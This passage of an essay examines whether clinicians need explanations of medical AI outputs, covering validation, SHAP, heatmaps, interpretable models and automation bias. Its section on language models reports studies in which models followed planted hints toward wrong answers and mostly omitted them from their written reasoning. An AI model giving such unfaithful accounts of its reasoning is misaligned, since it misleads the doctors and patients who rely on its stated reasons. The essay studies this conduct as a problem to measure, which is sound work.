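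Finally, patients may need explanations to contest a decision. *"Just" accuracy?* (2022) argues that fair procedure demands explainability when hospitals use AI to allocate scarce resources. A patient who can't find out why other people got the intensive care beds can't show that the reason was mistaken or discriminatory. This argument and the one from consent concern what doctors and hospitals owe patients, so they could succeed even if a doctor had excellent grounds for believing the output.

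### Responsibility without a justification

Few people dispute premise 1 when a clinician makes the decision. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026) gives the usual reason, that software isn't a moral agent. The premise is harder to defend for systems that act without a clinician's approval.

Taken literally, premise 2 is false. A doctor who follows a computer's advice for no good reason is still responsible for what she does, and she is the clearest example of a doctor who deserves blame. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021), whom Blackman and Veerapen quote, likewise hold physicians responsible when they use a reliable system and act without moral justification.

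Defenders of the argument should therefore replace premise 2 with the claim that a responsible clinician ought to make only decisions she can justify. This claim is much more plausible, and it turns the argument into a complaint about fairness. Blackman and Veerapen quote one author who asks how we can hold a person ultimately responsible while depriving them of the knowledge they need to meet that responsibility. On this view, hospitals and developers owe explanations to doctors as well as to patients.

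McCradden and Stedman (2024), in *Explaining decisions without explainability?*, argue that a doctor has to justify her decision, and that she can often do so without justifying the AI's output. They borrow the law's standard of reasonableness, under which a decision can be reasonable even if it turns out badly. In one of their examples, a tool predicts whether a patient is ready to leave hospital, meaning unlikely to need readmission within 48 hours. It makes the same prediction for two patients. One lives in the city centre, has private insurance and could easily come back. The other lives in a rural area, is underinsured and tends not to seek care when he needs it.

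A wrong prediction would do more harm to the rural patient, so the doctor can reasonably keep that patient and send the other home. Her reasons all concern the patients' circumstances, not how the tool made its prediction. McCradden and Stedman worry that a demand for explanations shifts attention from the patient to the tool. They would rather have doctors weigh all the available evidence and record the reasons for their decisions.

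Their second example is a doctor who types a patient's symptoms into ChatGPT to see which diagnoses it suggests. They compare accepting its answer as definite to clicking a random search result and calling that the diagnosis. The doctor should ask whether the plan would seem reasonable to a similar doctor without ChatGPT, and what would happen to the patient if it were wrong.

In both examples the output is only one piece of evidence, but the doctor still has to decide how much weight to give it, and she can't do that by considering the patient alone. If the discharge tool is wrong for half of all rural patients, she should give it almost no weight when she decides about the second man. Premise 3 requires her to know why the tool gave its output, but critics of the premise think it is enough to know how often the tool is wrong.

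### Drugs, scanners and guidelines

The best-known objection to premise 3 is that doctors constantly rely on things they can't explain. The philosopher Alex John London raised this objection in the Hastings Center Report in 2019. Blackman and Veerapen quote his remark that "decisions that are atheoretic, associationist, and opaque are commonplace in medicine". The standard example is lithium, which psychiatrists prescribe for bipolar disorder although nobody fully understands how it works. Trials showed that it works, and doctors consider that sufficient reason to prescribe it.

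London also thinks that explanations can be dangerous. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because a theory of the disease predicted that this would prevent recurrence. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Other papers in the review cite drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Doctors gave them to heart attack survivors, expecting fewer deaths, but more patients died. In both cases, measured results were a better guide to treatment than the explanation of why it should work.

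*Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) states the principle behind these examples by distinguishing explanation from justification. Patients care about how a treatment will affect them, and evidence of that effect justifies the treatment even if no one can explain how it works.

Chan replies that lithium is a poor comparison. A psychiatrist may not know how lithium works, but she knows why she chose it for this patient. If the patient belonged to a group that the trials had hardly included, she could choose something else for that reason. A doctor who receives a recommendation from an opaque model doesn't know which facts about the patient led to it. Blackman and Veerapen answer that the doctor can compare her patient with the people in the model's training data, just as the psychiatrist compares hers with the participants in the trials.

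Chan has identified a real difference between lithium and an opaque model. Lithium's unexplained effect on the brain comes after the doctor's decision, whereas the model's unexplained output is one of the reasons for the decision. But this doesn't show that the output is a bad reason. "This test is right for nine in ten patients like you" is a good reason to act, even if the doctor who gives it doesn't know how the test works.

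In 2023, Grote pointed out a more serious weakness in the comparison with drugs. Doctors generally assume that the results of a drug trial apply in other hospitals, but a model's performance can drop sharply even in another hospital in the same city. He cites a model for detecting diabetic retinopathy that outperformed expert ophthalmologists during training but couldn't grade many images taken in a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor.

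Blackman and Veerapen respond that problems like this come from the training data, so the remedy is for developers to be open about how they built and tested the model. They are right about Thailand, where nobody needed an explanation of the model's output to see that the photographs were too dark. The images for Mount Sinai's X-ray model, however, looked normal. Testing the model at a second hospital revealed that something was wrong but not what, and an explanation could have identified the cause.

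Durán and Jongsma prefer to compare opaque models with MRI scanners, which physicians operate responsibly without fully understanding them. Blackman and Veerapen reject this comparison, even though it supports their own position, because the radiologists who interpret the scans do understand the physics. They compare opaque models with clinical guidelines instead. About half of the recommendations in guidelines rest on expert opinion alone, yet doctors follow them, weigh them against other information and depart from them when a patient's situation calls for it. Blackman and Veerapen conclude that such guidelines are effectively black boxes too.

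That goes too far. A recommendation that rests on expert opinion has weak evidence behind it, but the experts can give their reasons, and often do so in the guideline itself. A doctor can read that they were worried about bleeding and notice that her patient has no particular risk of it. She can't do the same with a deep neural network, however strong the evidence for its accuracy. The comparison does show, more narrowly, that a doctor can responsibly use advice with known weaknesses as long as she remains free to reject it.

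Blackman and Veerapen also point to idiopathic illness, or illness with no known cause, and to diagnoses that doctors reach by ruling out everything else. They cite estimates that as many as two in three patients have a symptom for which doctors give no biomedical cause. These patients still consent to treatment, and nobody considers their consent invalid. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks consent requires a full explanation of the disease. It is less effective against Chan, because a doctor who diagnoses by exclusion can tell the patient which possibilities she considered and why she rejected each one.

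### Reliability as a justification

Durán and Jongsma offer a more general alternative to premise 3. They draw on reliabilism, the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't describe that process. Most people couldn't say how they recognise a friend's face, but they are right so often that we accept their word. On this theory, a doctor can be justified in believing an opaque model's output because the model is reliable. Durán and Jongsma think the doctor must still consider the output in the light of her expertise and the patient's values before deciding what to do.

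Holm contrasts two views of when a clinician is justified in using an opaque model's output. On what he calls the Explanation View, she is justified only if someone gives her a post-hoc explanation that lets her understand why the model produced the output. On the Validation View, she is justified if the model has passed the kind of testing that regulators expect of drugs and medical devices. The first view states a necessary condition and the second a sufficient one, so they conflict only over models that have passed the tests but come without an explanation.

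Holm defends a limited form of the Explanation View. He accepts that a clinician may sometimes be justified in deferring to a model simply because it has proved accurate. He requires explanations where doctor and patient should decide together, as in the breast cancer example. The patient can't weigh her options if nobody can tell her why one ranks above another. In effect, he accepts premise 3 for some medical decisions and rejects it for others.

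Blackman and Veerapen present a dilemma for anyone who wants explanations of recommended treatments. If the doctor knows about the treatments independently of the model, she can explain her plan to the patient without the model's reasons. If she doesn't, she couldn't judge an explanation anyway and would have to rely on the model's track record. But many doctors know enough to recognise a bad reason for a treatment, though not enough to do without the model. An oncologist might be unable to rank five drug combinations for a rare cancer, but would see at once that a ranking was worthless if it depended on a heart condition that the patient doesn't have.

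It isn't clear that patients would trade accuracy for explanations. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021) reports on two citizens' juries, in which members of the public heard witnesses and then discussed several uses of AI. The jurors favoured accuracy over explainability more strongly in the medical scenarios than in the others. However, the witnesses in the medical scenarios included a kidney patient waiting for a donor, who had an obvious interest in accuracy, while those in the other scenarios were people who would use the system at work. Even if most patients prefer accuracy, a doctor still owes some answer to a patient who asks for reasons.

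On whether patients can contest decisions, Blackman and Veerapen argue that defenders of explainability confuse opaque AI with automated decisions. If a doctor uses an opaque score to help allocate intensive care beds, patients can ask for her reasons and challenge them. This works only if she has reasons of her own. If a hospital admits patients strictly in order of their scores, the doctor who signs the admissions can tell a patient who was passed over only that his score was too low.

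The Validation View also depends on what the tests measure. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes an opaque model in Copenhagen that analysed emergency calls and alerted the dispatcher when it detected a cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it detected more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, and did so faster, though a larger share of its alerts were false. In a later randomised trial on live calls, dispatchers did not identify significantly more cardiac arrests with the alerts than without them.

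Hildt thinks the lack of explanations may have contributed, because dispatchers had no way to tell whether an alert was right. She also mentions poor training and the number of false alerts, but no study has established the reason. Whatever the reason, the model's accuracy alone did not show that using it would help patients. Supporters of the Validation View should therefore ask for trials of the model together with the people who will use it.

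Amann and colleagues also weaken premise 3. They argue that good performance is enough only when an explanation isn't possible. But if a doctor really couldn't justify a decision without an explanation, she would have to ignore a model that couldn't be explained, however well it performed. Amann and colleagues are instead defending a duty for developers to provide explanations where they can, which is a more reasonable demand than premise 3 and leaves room for some opaque models.

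How far such a duty should go depends on what explanations cost. London argues that any preference for a less accurate model puts patients at risk. Blackman and Veerapen add a mathematical argument. The explainable models for a task are a subset of all possible models for it, so:

accuracy of the best explainable model ≤ accuracy of the best model of any kind

This is true, but developers can only use the best model they can train on limited data, not the best possible one, and a simple model is sometimes less likely to pick up accidental patterns that don't hold elsewhere. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin denies that deep learning models necessarily predict better than interpretable ones. The inequality also doesn't count against post-hoc explanations, because they leave the model and its accuracy unchanged.

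### A disagreement about a rower

A hypothetical case shows what testing can and can't do for a doctor. A model checks electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle that can cause sudden death during exercise. Its developers tested it thoroughly on patients at cardiology clinics. Most of the patients were over 50, and 15% of them all had the disease. The model's sensitivity was 90% and its specificity 95%, so about 76% of the patients it flagged had the disease.

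A 22-year-old rower has a routine check before a championship on Saturday. Her doctor thinks the recording shows only harmless changes from years of hard training, but the model raises an alarm. The developers tested the model on almost no athletes.

The doctor can work out part of what she needs to know. The disease is much rarer among young athletes than among patients at a cardiology clinic. If 2 in 1,000 athletes have it, and the model's sensitivity and specificity are the same for them as for clinic patients, only about 3.5% of alarms will be right. But nobody has measured the specificity among athletes, and it may well be lower, because training can make a healthy heart look abnormal on the recording. If it is 80%, meaning that one healthy athlete in five gets a false alarm, only about 0.9% of alarms will be right.

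The doctor can still justify ordering an ultrasound scan of the heart, because the scan is painless and worth doing for a fatal disease whether the patient's chance of having it is 3.5% or 0.9%. McCradden and Stedman would regard this decision as defensible, and the doctor doesn't need to know why the model flagged the patient.

Suppose that the earliest appointment for a scan is next week. If the doctor tells the rower to withdraw, a healthy young woman will probably miss the race she has trained for all year. If the doctor tells her to compete, there is a small chance that she will die. A faithful explanation of the alarm could change the doctor's advice. If the model had responded to unusually large voltages, which are common in trained athletes, the doctor would have good reason to think the alarm was false. If it had responded to inverted T waves (a change in the shape of the recording)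 in the leads that record the left side of the heart, the doctor should worry much more, because training doesn't usually cause inversion there. An explanation could therefore settle the disagreement in favour of either the doctor or the model, as Amann and colleagues claim explanations can.

Critics can reply that the doctor could look for inverted T waves herself. The alarm gives her a reason to check the recording again, and if she finds them, she has independently confirmed the output, as Chan recommends. This is a good reply when the model has responded to a sign that doctors know. If it has responded to a pattern that no cardiologist would recognise, neither a second look nor most explanations will help. The doctor would see a highlighted stretch of the recording without knowing what it meant.

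If the doctor can't confirm the alarm, Chan suggests asking a colleague. If she still disagrees with the model, he thinks she may follow her own judgement, or tell the patient about the disagreement and let the patient choose. Following her own judgement could be a mistake with an older patient at a cardiology clinic, because the model may have a better record there than the doctor does. But the model has no record with patients like the rower to weigh against the doctor's training.

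The doctor also had to judge that the rower was unlike the patients in the tests, which she couldn't learn from the test results alone. The rower differs from those patients in age, fitness, height and many other ways. The doctor assumes that fitness matters and height doesn't, because she knows how exercise affects the heart. But she needs to know which differences affect the model, and these may include some that no doctor would think of, such as the make of the machine. Blackman and Veerapen's advice to compare the patient with the training data is sound, but a doctor needs some idea of which comparisons to make before she can follow it.

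Further tests on athletes would help, but there is little time for them before Saturday's race, and no set of tests can cover every combination of characteristics. A general explanation of what the model responds to would also help, as would a list of the conditions in which it is known to fail. A doctor with that information might not need an explanation of each output. Premise 3 is therefore too strong as stated, but the Validation View requires too little of doctors if it allows them to apply an overall error rate to every patient.

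Neither tests nor explanations can determine how much risk the rower should accept for the sake of the race. Like Parsons and Rodman, Holm thinks such choices depend partly on the patient's values.

### Philosophical and empirical premises

Premises 1 and 2 are philosophical, so no experiment could show that clinicians ought to be responsible for decisions or able to justify them. People who reject these premises disagree with those who accept them about what doctors owe to patients or what responsibility is.

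Premise 3 is also partly philosophical. A reliabilist and a critic of reliabilism could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether a good record justifies believing its output. But how accurate a model remains in other hospitals and for other kinds of patients is an empirical question, and the answer will differ between models. A doctor needs reasons much less from a model whose accuracy barely changes between hospitals than from one like the X-ray model at Mount Sinai.

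Premise 4 is an empirical claim, true only if the explanations are faithful to what the model did and doctors can use them to tell good advice from bad. Holm argues that such explanations are possible by comparing them with the ideal gas law, which describes no real gas exactly but still helps people understand how gases behave. Physicists can rely on that law because they have measured where it holds and where it breaks down. Holm accepts that explanations of AI do not yet meet this standard, and McCradden and Stedman think no current method has been proven for individual patients.

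## What an explanation of a model's output shows

Developers use the word "explanation" for several things, including lists of numbers, coloured X-rays, models simple enough to read, and paragraphs of prose. Premise 4 could be true of some of these and false of others. It requires explanations to be faithful, meaning that they describe what produced the output. Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility. An unfaithful explanation may be convincing, and a faithful one will look absurd if the model relies on something absurd.

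### Feature contributions

A feature is one item of a model's input, such as a patient's temperature. Feature contributions divide a prediction among the features, so a doctor can see how much each one raised or lowered it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known way of calculating them. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally.

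Suppose a hypothetical model estimates the risk of pneumonia from two features. The risk is 10% for a patient with neither sign, 20% with fever alone, 30% with low oxygen alone and 60% with both. For a patient with both, SHAP has to divide a rise of 50 percentage points. How much each feature adds depends on which one we add first, so SHAP takes the average over both orders:

| Order | Fever adds | Low oxygen adds |
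|---|---|---|
| Fever first | 20 − 10 = 10 | 60 − 20 = 40 |
| Low oxygen first | 60 − 30 = 30 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

The general formula does the same for any number of features. Writing φ(i) for the contribution of feature i:

φ(i) = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

M is the number of features, S is any set of features that leaves out i (including the empty set), |S| is the number of features in that set, and f(S) is the prediction from those features alone. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, this share is always ½, so fever contributes ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (60 − 30) = 20 points, and low oxygen contributes ½ × (30 − 10) + ½ × (60 − 20) = 30 points.

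The contributions add up to the full rise of 50 points, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They also require that absent features contribute nothing, and that a feature's contribution never fall when the model changes in a way that gives the feature more influence. They prove that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values have all three properties.

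Fever alone adds 10 points and low oxygen alone adds 20. A patient with both gets another 20 points, which SHAP splits equally between the two features. A doctor who reads "fever: 20 points" can't tell that half of those points depend on the oxygen level.

She also cannot learn from the numbers what causes pneumonia. An infection in the lungs causes the fever and the low oxygen. If the patient takes paracetamol and his temperature returns to normal, the model's estimate falls from 60% to 30%, but he is as likely to have pneumonia as he was before. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) warns that clinicians may read such explanations as causal when they reflect only correlations. The contributions would also be the same if the model were badly wrong and only 5% of patients with both signs had pneumonia.

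The example compares the patient with someone whose temperature and oxygen are normal. Lundberg and Lee instead treat a feature outside S as unknown, and average the model's predictions over patients who share the known features. Breathing rate can then have a nonzero contribution even if the model ignores it, because patients who breathe fast tend to have low oxygen.

Software often avoids this by filling in the unknown features as if they were independent of the known ones, but it then runs the model on patients who could hardly exist, such as one with kidney failure and normal kidney test results. An exact calculation for 46 features would also involve about 70 trillion sets of features, so programs estimate the result from samples. Two programs can therefore report different contributions for the same patient and model.

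### Heatmaps

The features of an image are its pixels, but a radiologist cannot interpret a single pixel, so heatmaps colour whole regions according to how much they influenced the output. One common method, Grad-CAM, uses a late layer of the network, where the image is represented as a coarse grid. It calculates which cells did most to raise the score for a diagnosis, then enlarges the result to cover the original image.

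*Building Trustworthy Clinical AI*, a blog post about a 2025 comment in Nature, points out that heatmaps show where a model focused but not why it reached its conclusion. A red patch over the lower right lung could mean that the model detected pneumonia there or that it responded to a chest tube. The doctor learns more when the patch is in the wrong place, such as over the label in the corner of the X-ray, because she then has good reason to distrust the output.

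In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, the best-known criticism of these methods, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanations are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. They would rather have developers test models rigorously, both where the models were built and elsewhere, and they warn against requiring explainability for clinical use. Boris Babic and colleagues made a similar criticism the same year. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* quotes their term "ersatz understanding" for the false impression that a post-hoc explanation has helped us understand the model.

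Later tests have partly supported this criticism. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues ran a localisation test, which compares the coloured region with the place where people see the disease. According to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, they tested seven methods on signs of ten conditions, such as lung lesions and fluid around the lungs. Grad-CAM fell furthest short of the human benchmark on abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes. It also did worse when the model was less confident, which is when a doctor would most want to know what the model had responded to.

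A faithful heatmap can score low on a localisation test. If a model recognises the X-ray machine, as the one at Mount Sinai did, a faithful heatmap will highlight the traces of the machine and fail the test. To test faithfulness, researchers can keep only the parts of the image that the heatmap ranks highest and measure how much of the model's score remains.

In 2024, *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* reported such a test on chest X-rays. Keeping randomly chosen parts of the image scored 0.683 (higher is better). The best method scored 0.735, but Grad-CAM scored 0.594, and four other methods also did worse than random choice. The paper urges caution about this measure because several of the low-scoring methods did better on a related measure and produced more focused heatmaps. A focused heatmap may simply match what doctors expect to see, but the disagreement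 between the two measures leaves hospitals without an agreed way to check that a heatmap is faithful.

Publications from 2026 repeat many of the same doubts. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, finds that explanations are unstable, have limited fidelity to the model and lack clinical validation. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, including Ghassemi, go further in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), arguing that a post-hoc explanation must be either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. If it matched the model completely, people could read it instead of the model, and the model would no longer be a black box.

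This argument equates an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. The contributions of 20 and 30 points leave out most of what the pneumonia model does, but they are correct measurements. A better reason to doubt explanations is that users usually can't check whether they are correct. The two publications show that many experts remain unconvinced, but they provide little evidence about whether the newest methods are better, because neither reports a new test of heatmaps.

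### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the input that would have changed the output. Suppose a hospital orders a chest X-ray for everyone whose estimated risk of pneumonia is above 40%. A patient with fever and low oxygen is at 60%. With a normal temperature he would have been at 30%, and with normal oxygen at 20%, so either change would have put him below the threshold. Software that shows only one of these counterfactuals may give the impression that there was only one reason for the X-ray.

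Counterfactuals are the easiest post-hoc explanations to check, because a doctor with access to the model can rerun it with the changed value or with others she chooses. In Ibrahim and Hudson's sepsis case, the model relied heavily on heart rate, which the patient's beta-blocker had lowered. A doctor who knew this could have entered the higher rate expected without the drug and seen whether the model still classed the patient as low risk. Such tests require software that allows them and someone who suspects a problem.

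Like feature contributions, a counterfactual describes the model, not the patient's body. The statement "If this patient did not have asthma, his predicted risk of dying would be higher" can be accurate about a model and still be a terrible reason to send him home.

### Interpretable models and the asthma error

An interpretable model needs no separate explanation, because people can read the model itself. The best-known argument for such models comes from a pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective. The error came to light in a mid-1990s project to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what happened.

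In a project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of patients they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing would score 0.5. A less accurate system in the same project produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowered the risk of dying from pneumonia.

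The pattern was real, but it reflected the aggressive intensive care these patients had received. A hospital that used the rule to choose outpatients would have denied these patients the care that was keeping them alive.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it. They decided against the networks because they couldn't tell what other such patterns the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received more aggressive care and so appeared to be at low risk. The researchers used logistic regression instead, because anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

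This case is awkward for those who, like Ghassemi and colleagues, would rely on validation instead of explanations. The patients in the test data had received the same aggressive care, so the asthma pattern improved the model's test results. A test at another hospital wouldn't have exposed the error either, if that hospital treated asthma the same way. A trial in which the model decided whom to admit might have exposed it, but would have harmed patients with asthma. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unrepaired model suits a health insurer. An insurer wants to know who will die under current care, whereas a doctor has to decide what the care should be.

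Caruana and colleagues later applied a newer kind of interpretable model to data on 14,199 pneumonia patients. It gives each feature its own graph, reads a score for the patient from each graph, and adds the scores up, along with scores for a few pairs of features:

risk score = constant + score for age + score for asthma + … + scores for pairs

The model had 56 such terms. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 for random forests, which are opaque, and the 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and an expert could correct this by deleting or redrawing the graph.

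Recognising an error still takes medical knowledge, and sometimes further investigation. A history of chest pain and chronic lung disease also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had received earlier and more aggressive care too, but said they would need to investigate before changing the model. A post-hoc method might also have exposed the asthma error, since it would probably have shown asthma lowering the predicted risk in many patients. The interpretable model adds certainty that the graph is what the model uses, and a precise way to correct it.

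Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should design interpretable models from the start, because trying to explain opaque ones is likely to perpetuate bad practice. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model, and says that high-stakes decisions probably never require an opaque one.

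Rudin's case is strong for tables of measurements like the pneumonia data, where the readable model was as accurate as its competitors. It is weaker for images, because nobody could make sense of a graph for each pixel. Interpretable models for images are still possible, and Rudin has worked on one that classifies breast masses by comparing them with earlier cases. But nobody has an interpretable substitute for a large language model. Developers have mostly not followed her advice, and *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* (2026) reports that post-hoc methods dominate clinical AI.

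### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model makes part of an image classifier readable. It first estimates findings that doctors already use, such as a tumour's grade or inflammation, and then bases its output on them. *Building Trustworthy Clinical AI* gives the example of a model that rates a tumour as low-grade when the clinician knows it is high-grade. The clinician can correct that one finding, and the model recalculates its output. If a pattern in the image matches no known concept, the model can mark it as unknown and pass the case to a person.

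The step from the image to the findings remains opaque, but that matters less than it would for a diagnosis, because a pathologist can look at the slide and judge the grade for herself. Chan asks for this kind of independent confirmation. The approach works less well for signs that no doctor has named. The model may lose accuracy if developers leave those out, but if they let it use them alongside the named findings, the list no longer fully explains the output. The estimates can also carry extra information. For example, a model might learn to rate tumours from one hospital as slightly more likely to be high-grade, and the doctor would see only a believable number.

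### The written reasons of a language model

A language model can explain its answer in ordinary medical prose. Developers often have it write out its reasoning step by step before it answers, which they call chain-of-thought. The model generates these steps as it generates any other text, and its answer may not depend on them, even though they look like a record of how it reached that answer.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In one experiment, they added a hint that a wrong option was correct. ChatGPT chose that option in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%. Without hints, the models had answered between 86% and 92% of the questions correctly, so the hint must have changed most of these answers. Claude mentioned the hint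 in its explanations in 51% of cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. When the hint changed the answer, an explanation that discusses only the symptoms leaves out the reason the model chose it.

Medical records contain many hints, such as the suspected diagnosis in a referral letter. These are usually subtler than those in the experiment, so the percentages may not carry over. There is also some dispute about what the omission proves. One reply to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This may be true if the steps accurately report other influences on the answer. But a doctor who wants a second opinion needs to know when the model has merely repeated the diagnosis in the referral letter.

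Another experiment by Afolabi and colleagues is harder to interpret because exam questions contain overlapping clues. They had the models quote the part of the question that each step of their reasoning relied on, then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer, which the researchers regard as likely evidence that the reasons were often rationalisations. But one question describes a baby with recurrent infections, light skin, silver hair and unusual-looking white blood cells. A specialist who had relied on all four signs would make the same diagnosis without the silver hair.

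Overall, the removals slightly reduced the accuracy of all three models. The researchers also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right ones wrong. This doesn't mean the reasons were harming accuracy, because ChatGPT started with only 8 wrong answers and 92 right ones.

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed clinical details in exam questions, such as the patient's age, the severity of a condition or whether the patient had a fever, and examined the models' written reasoning. When they replaced "acute" mountain sickness with "chronic" in one question, the small model Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form. In 72.9% of cases across eleven openly available models, the reasoning did not mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same.

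Keeping the same answer was usually reasonable. Two doctors reviewed 197 of the altered questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. But the reasoning did not mention the new detail, which is worrying. A model could in principle process the detail and omit it as irrelevant, so Xu and colleagues also damaged the reasoning. They cut it short, deleted a step or replaced a decisive word, and let the model continue from there. Across all 14 models, the median change in accuracy was about zero, so the answers seem to have depended very little on the written steps.

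Xu and colleagues call such reasoning decorative, which they distinguish from unfaithful reasoning. Decorative steps do not drive the answer, but they may still correctly describe what did, or help a reader check the answer. The eleven open models are also small, and several answered only about half of the questions correctly. For the three commercial models, the researchers had the answers but not the altered reasoning, so the 72.9% figure does not cover them or the most capable models of 2026.

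Other recent work gives doctors no better grounds for trusting a model's stated reasons. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that on 150 exam questions, correct answers often had less faithful explanations than wrong ones. Overlapping clues in easy questions may partly explain this, but a correct answer is still no sign of a faithful explanation. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) finds that models reason inconsistently across clinically similar cases. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, calls faithfulness the clearest gap in current evaluations. It found no clinical study that compared a model's stated reasons with its internal calculations.

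### What a clinician can check about one patient

| Explanation | Question it addresses | What a clinician can check |
|---|---|---|
| Feature contributions | How much did each item of data raise or lower the prediction? | Whether an influential item is wrong or misleading for this patient |
| Heatmap | Which regions of the image influenced the output? | Whether the coloured region is obviously irrelevant |
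| Counterfactual | What change in the data would have changed the output? | Whether the output really changes when she enters the new value |
| Interpretable model | How does the model calculate its output? | Every step of the calculation |
| Concept bottleneck model | Which medical findings led to the output? | Whether the patient has each finding |
| Written reasons | What arguments support the answer? | Whether the facts match the record and the argument is medically sound |

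Suppose the doctor sees that low oxygen contributed 30 points to the estimate for her pneumonia patient. She notices that his fingers are cold, which can make the sensor read too low. She warms his hand and measures again. The new reading is normal, and the model's estimate falls from 60% to 20%. The explanation has helped her find a mistake in the data, but it does not show whether 20% is the right risk for a patient with fever and normal oxygen. To judge that, she needs to know how often such patients turn out to have pneumonia.

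Premise 4 therefore holds for interpretable models, which show the doctor exactly why they gave their output. For concept bottleneck models, it holds only for the step from the findings to the output. Feature contributions and counterfactuals provide part of the knowledge the premise requires, if the software calculates them properly. Heatmaps provide less. Written reasons do not reliably provide any of it, but they may be the most useful of the six for a doctor who treats them as arguments to check against the patient's record. If a language model recommends a drug and gives the patient's healthy kidneys as the reason, she can look up the kidney tests without knowing whether they influenced the recommendation.

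## Automation bias: how often clinicians follow wrong advice, and what reduces it

An explanation can help a doctor catch an error only if she checks it. The doctor who warmed her patient's hand and measured his oxygen again did check, but she could have accepted the model's estimate of 60% and moved on. Accepting it without enough checking would have been automation bias. This bias matters for responsibility because a clinician's signature protects patients only if she rejects wrong outputs more often than right ones.

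### Errors of commission and omission

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in research on pilots. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, repeats the formal definition, in which people treat a computer's prompts as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a heuristic being a mental shortcut. A doctor with this bias still makes the decision, but relies on the computer's flag instead of checking the evidence.

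The definition covers errors of commission, when people act on a wrong output, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. In the screening example, a doctor makes an error of commission if she orders further tests for a healthy patient because of one of the 95 false alarms. She makes an error of omission if she passes one of the 5 missed patients as healthy because the system raised no alarm.

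Errors of omission are harder to trace. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, imagine a radiology department whose software finds 95% of lung nodules. When the software reports nothing, the radiologist looks less carefully and misses a nodule. The incident report will record a radiologist's oversight and may not mention the software, because it raised no alert. Karraz and Shahin call this "AI Omission Trust" and treat it as distinct from automation bias, although Mosier's definition already covers it. They make a good point about incident reports, though. A hospital that counts only the wrong alerts its doctors followed will underestimate automation bias.

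Automation bias overlaps with anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. A doctor can anchor on a colleague's guess or on her own first impression, with no computer involved. She can also anchor on a computer's output without accepting it fully. Researchers measure how far advice moves someone with a ratio called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

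Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells on a slide are tumour cells, the software reports 40%, and she settles on 30%. She has moved 10 of the 20 percentage points towards the software's figure, so the weight of advice is 0.5. If a genetic test requires at least 25% tumour cells and her first estimate was right, this shift is enough to make her wrongly accept the sample for testing.

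Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stuck on Suggestions* that moving halfway toward advice, a weight of 0.5, is generally rational when the advice is well-intentioned and independent of one's own estimate, so it isn't necessarily a sign of bias. People usually move only about 30% of the way. In one study, general practitioners estimating patients' cancer risk with an AI's help moved about 54% of the way.

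Justified trust can also be mistaken for automation bias, because the bias lies in how people reach a decision and experiments mostly record only the decision. A doctor who examines an ambiguous scan and then defers to a system with a strong record on such scans has good reason to trust it, even if it turns out to be wrong. Another doctor who accepts a correct answer without looking at the scan shows automation bias, though no harm follows.

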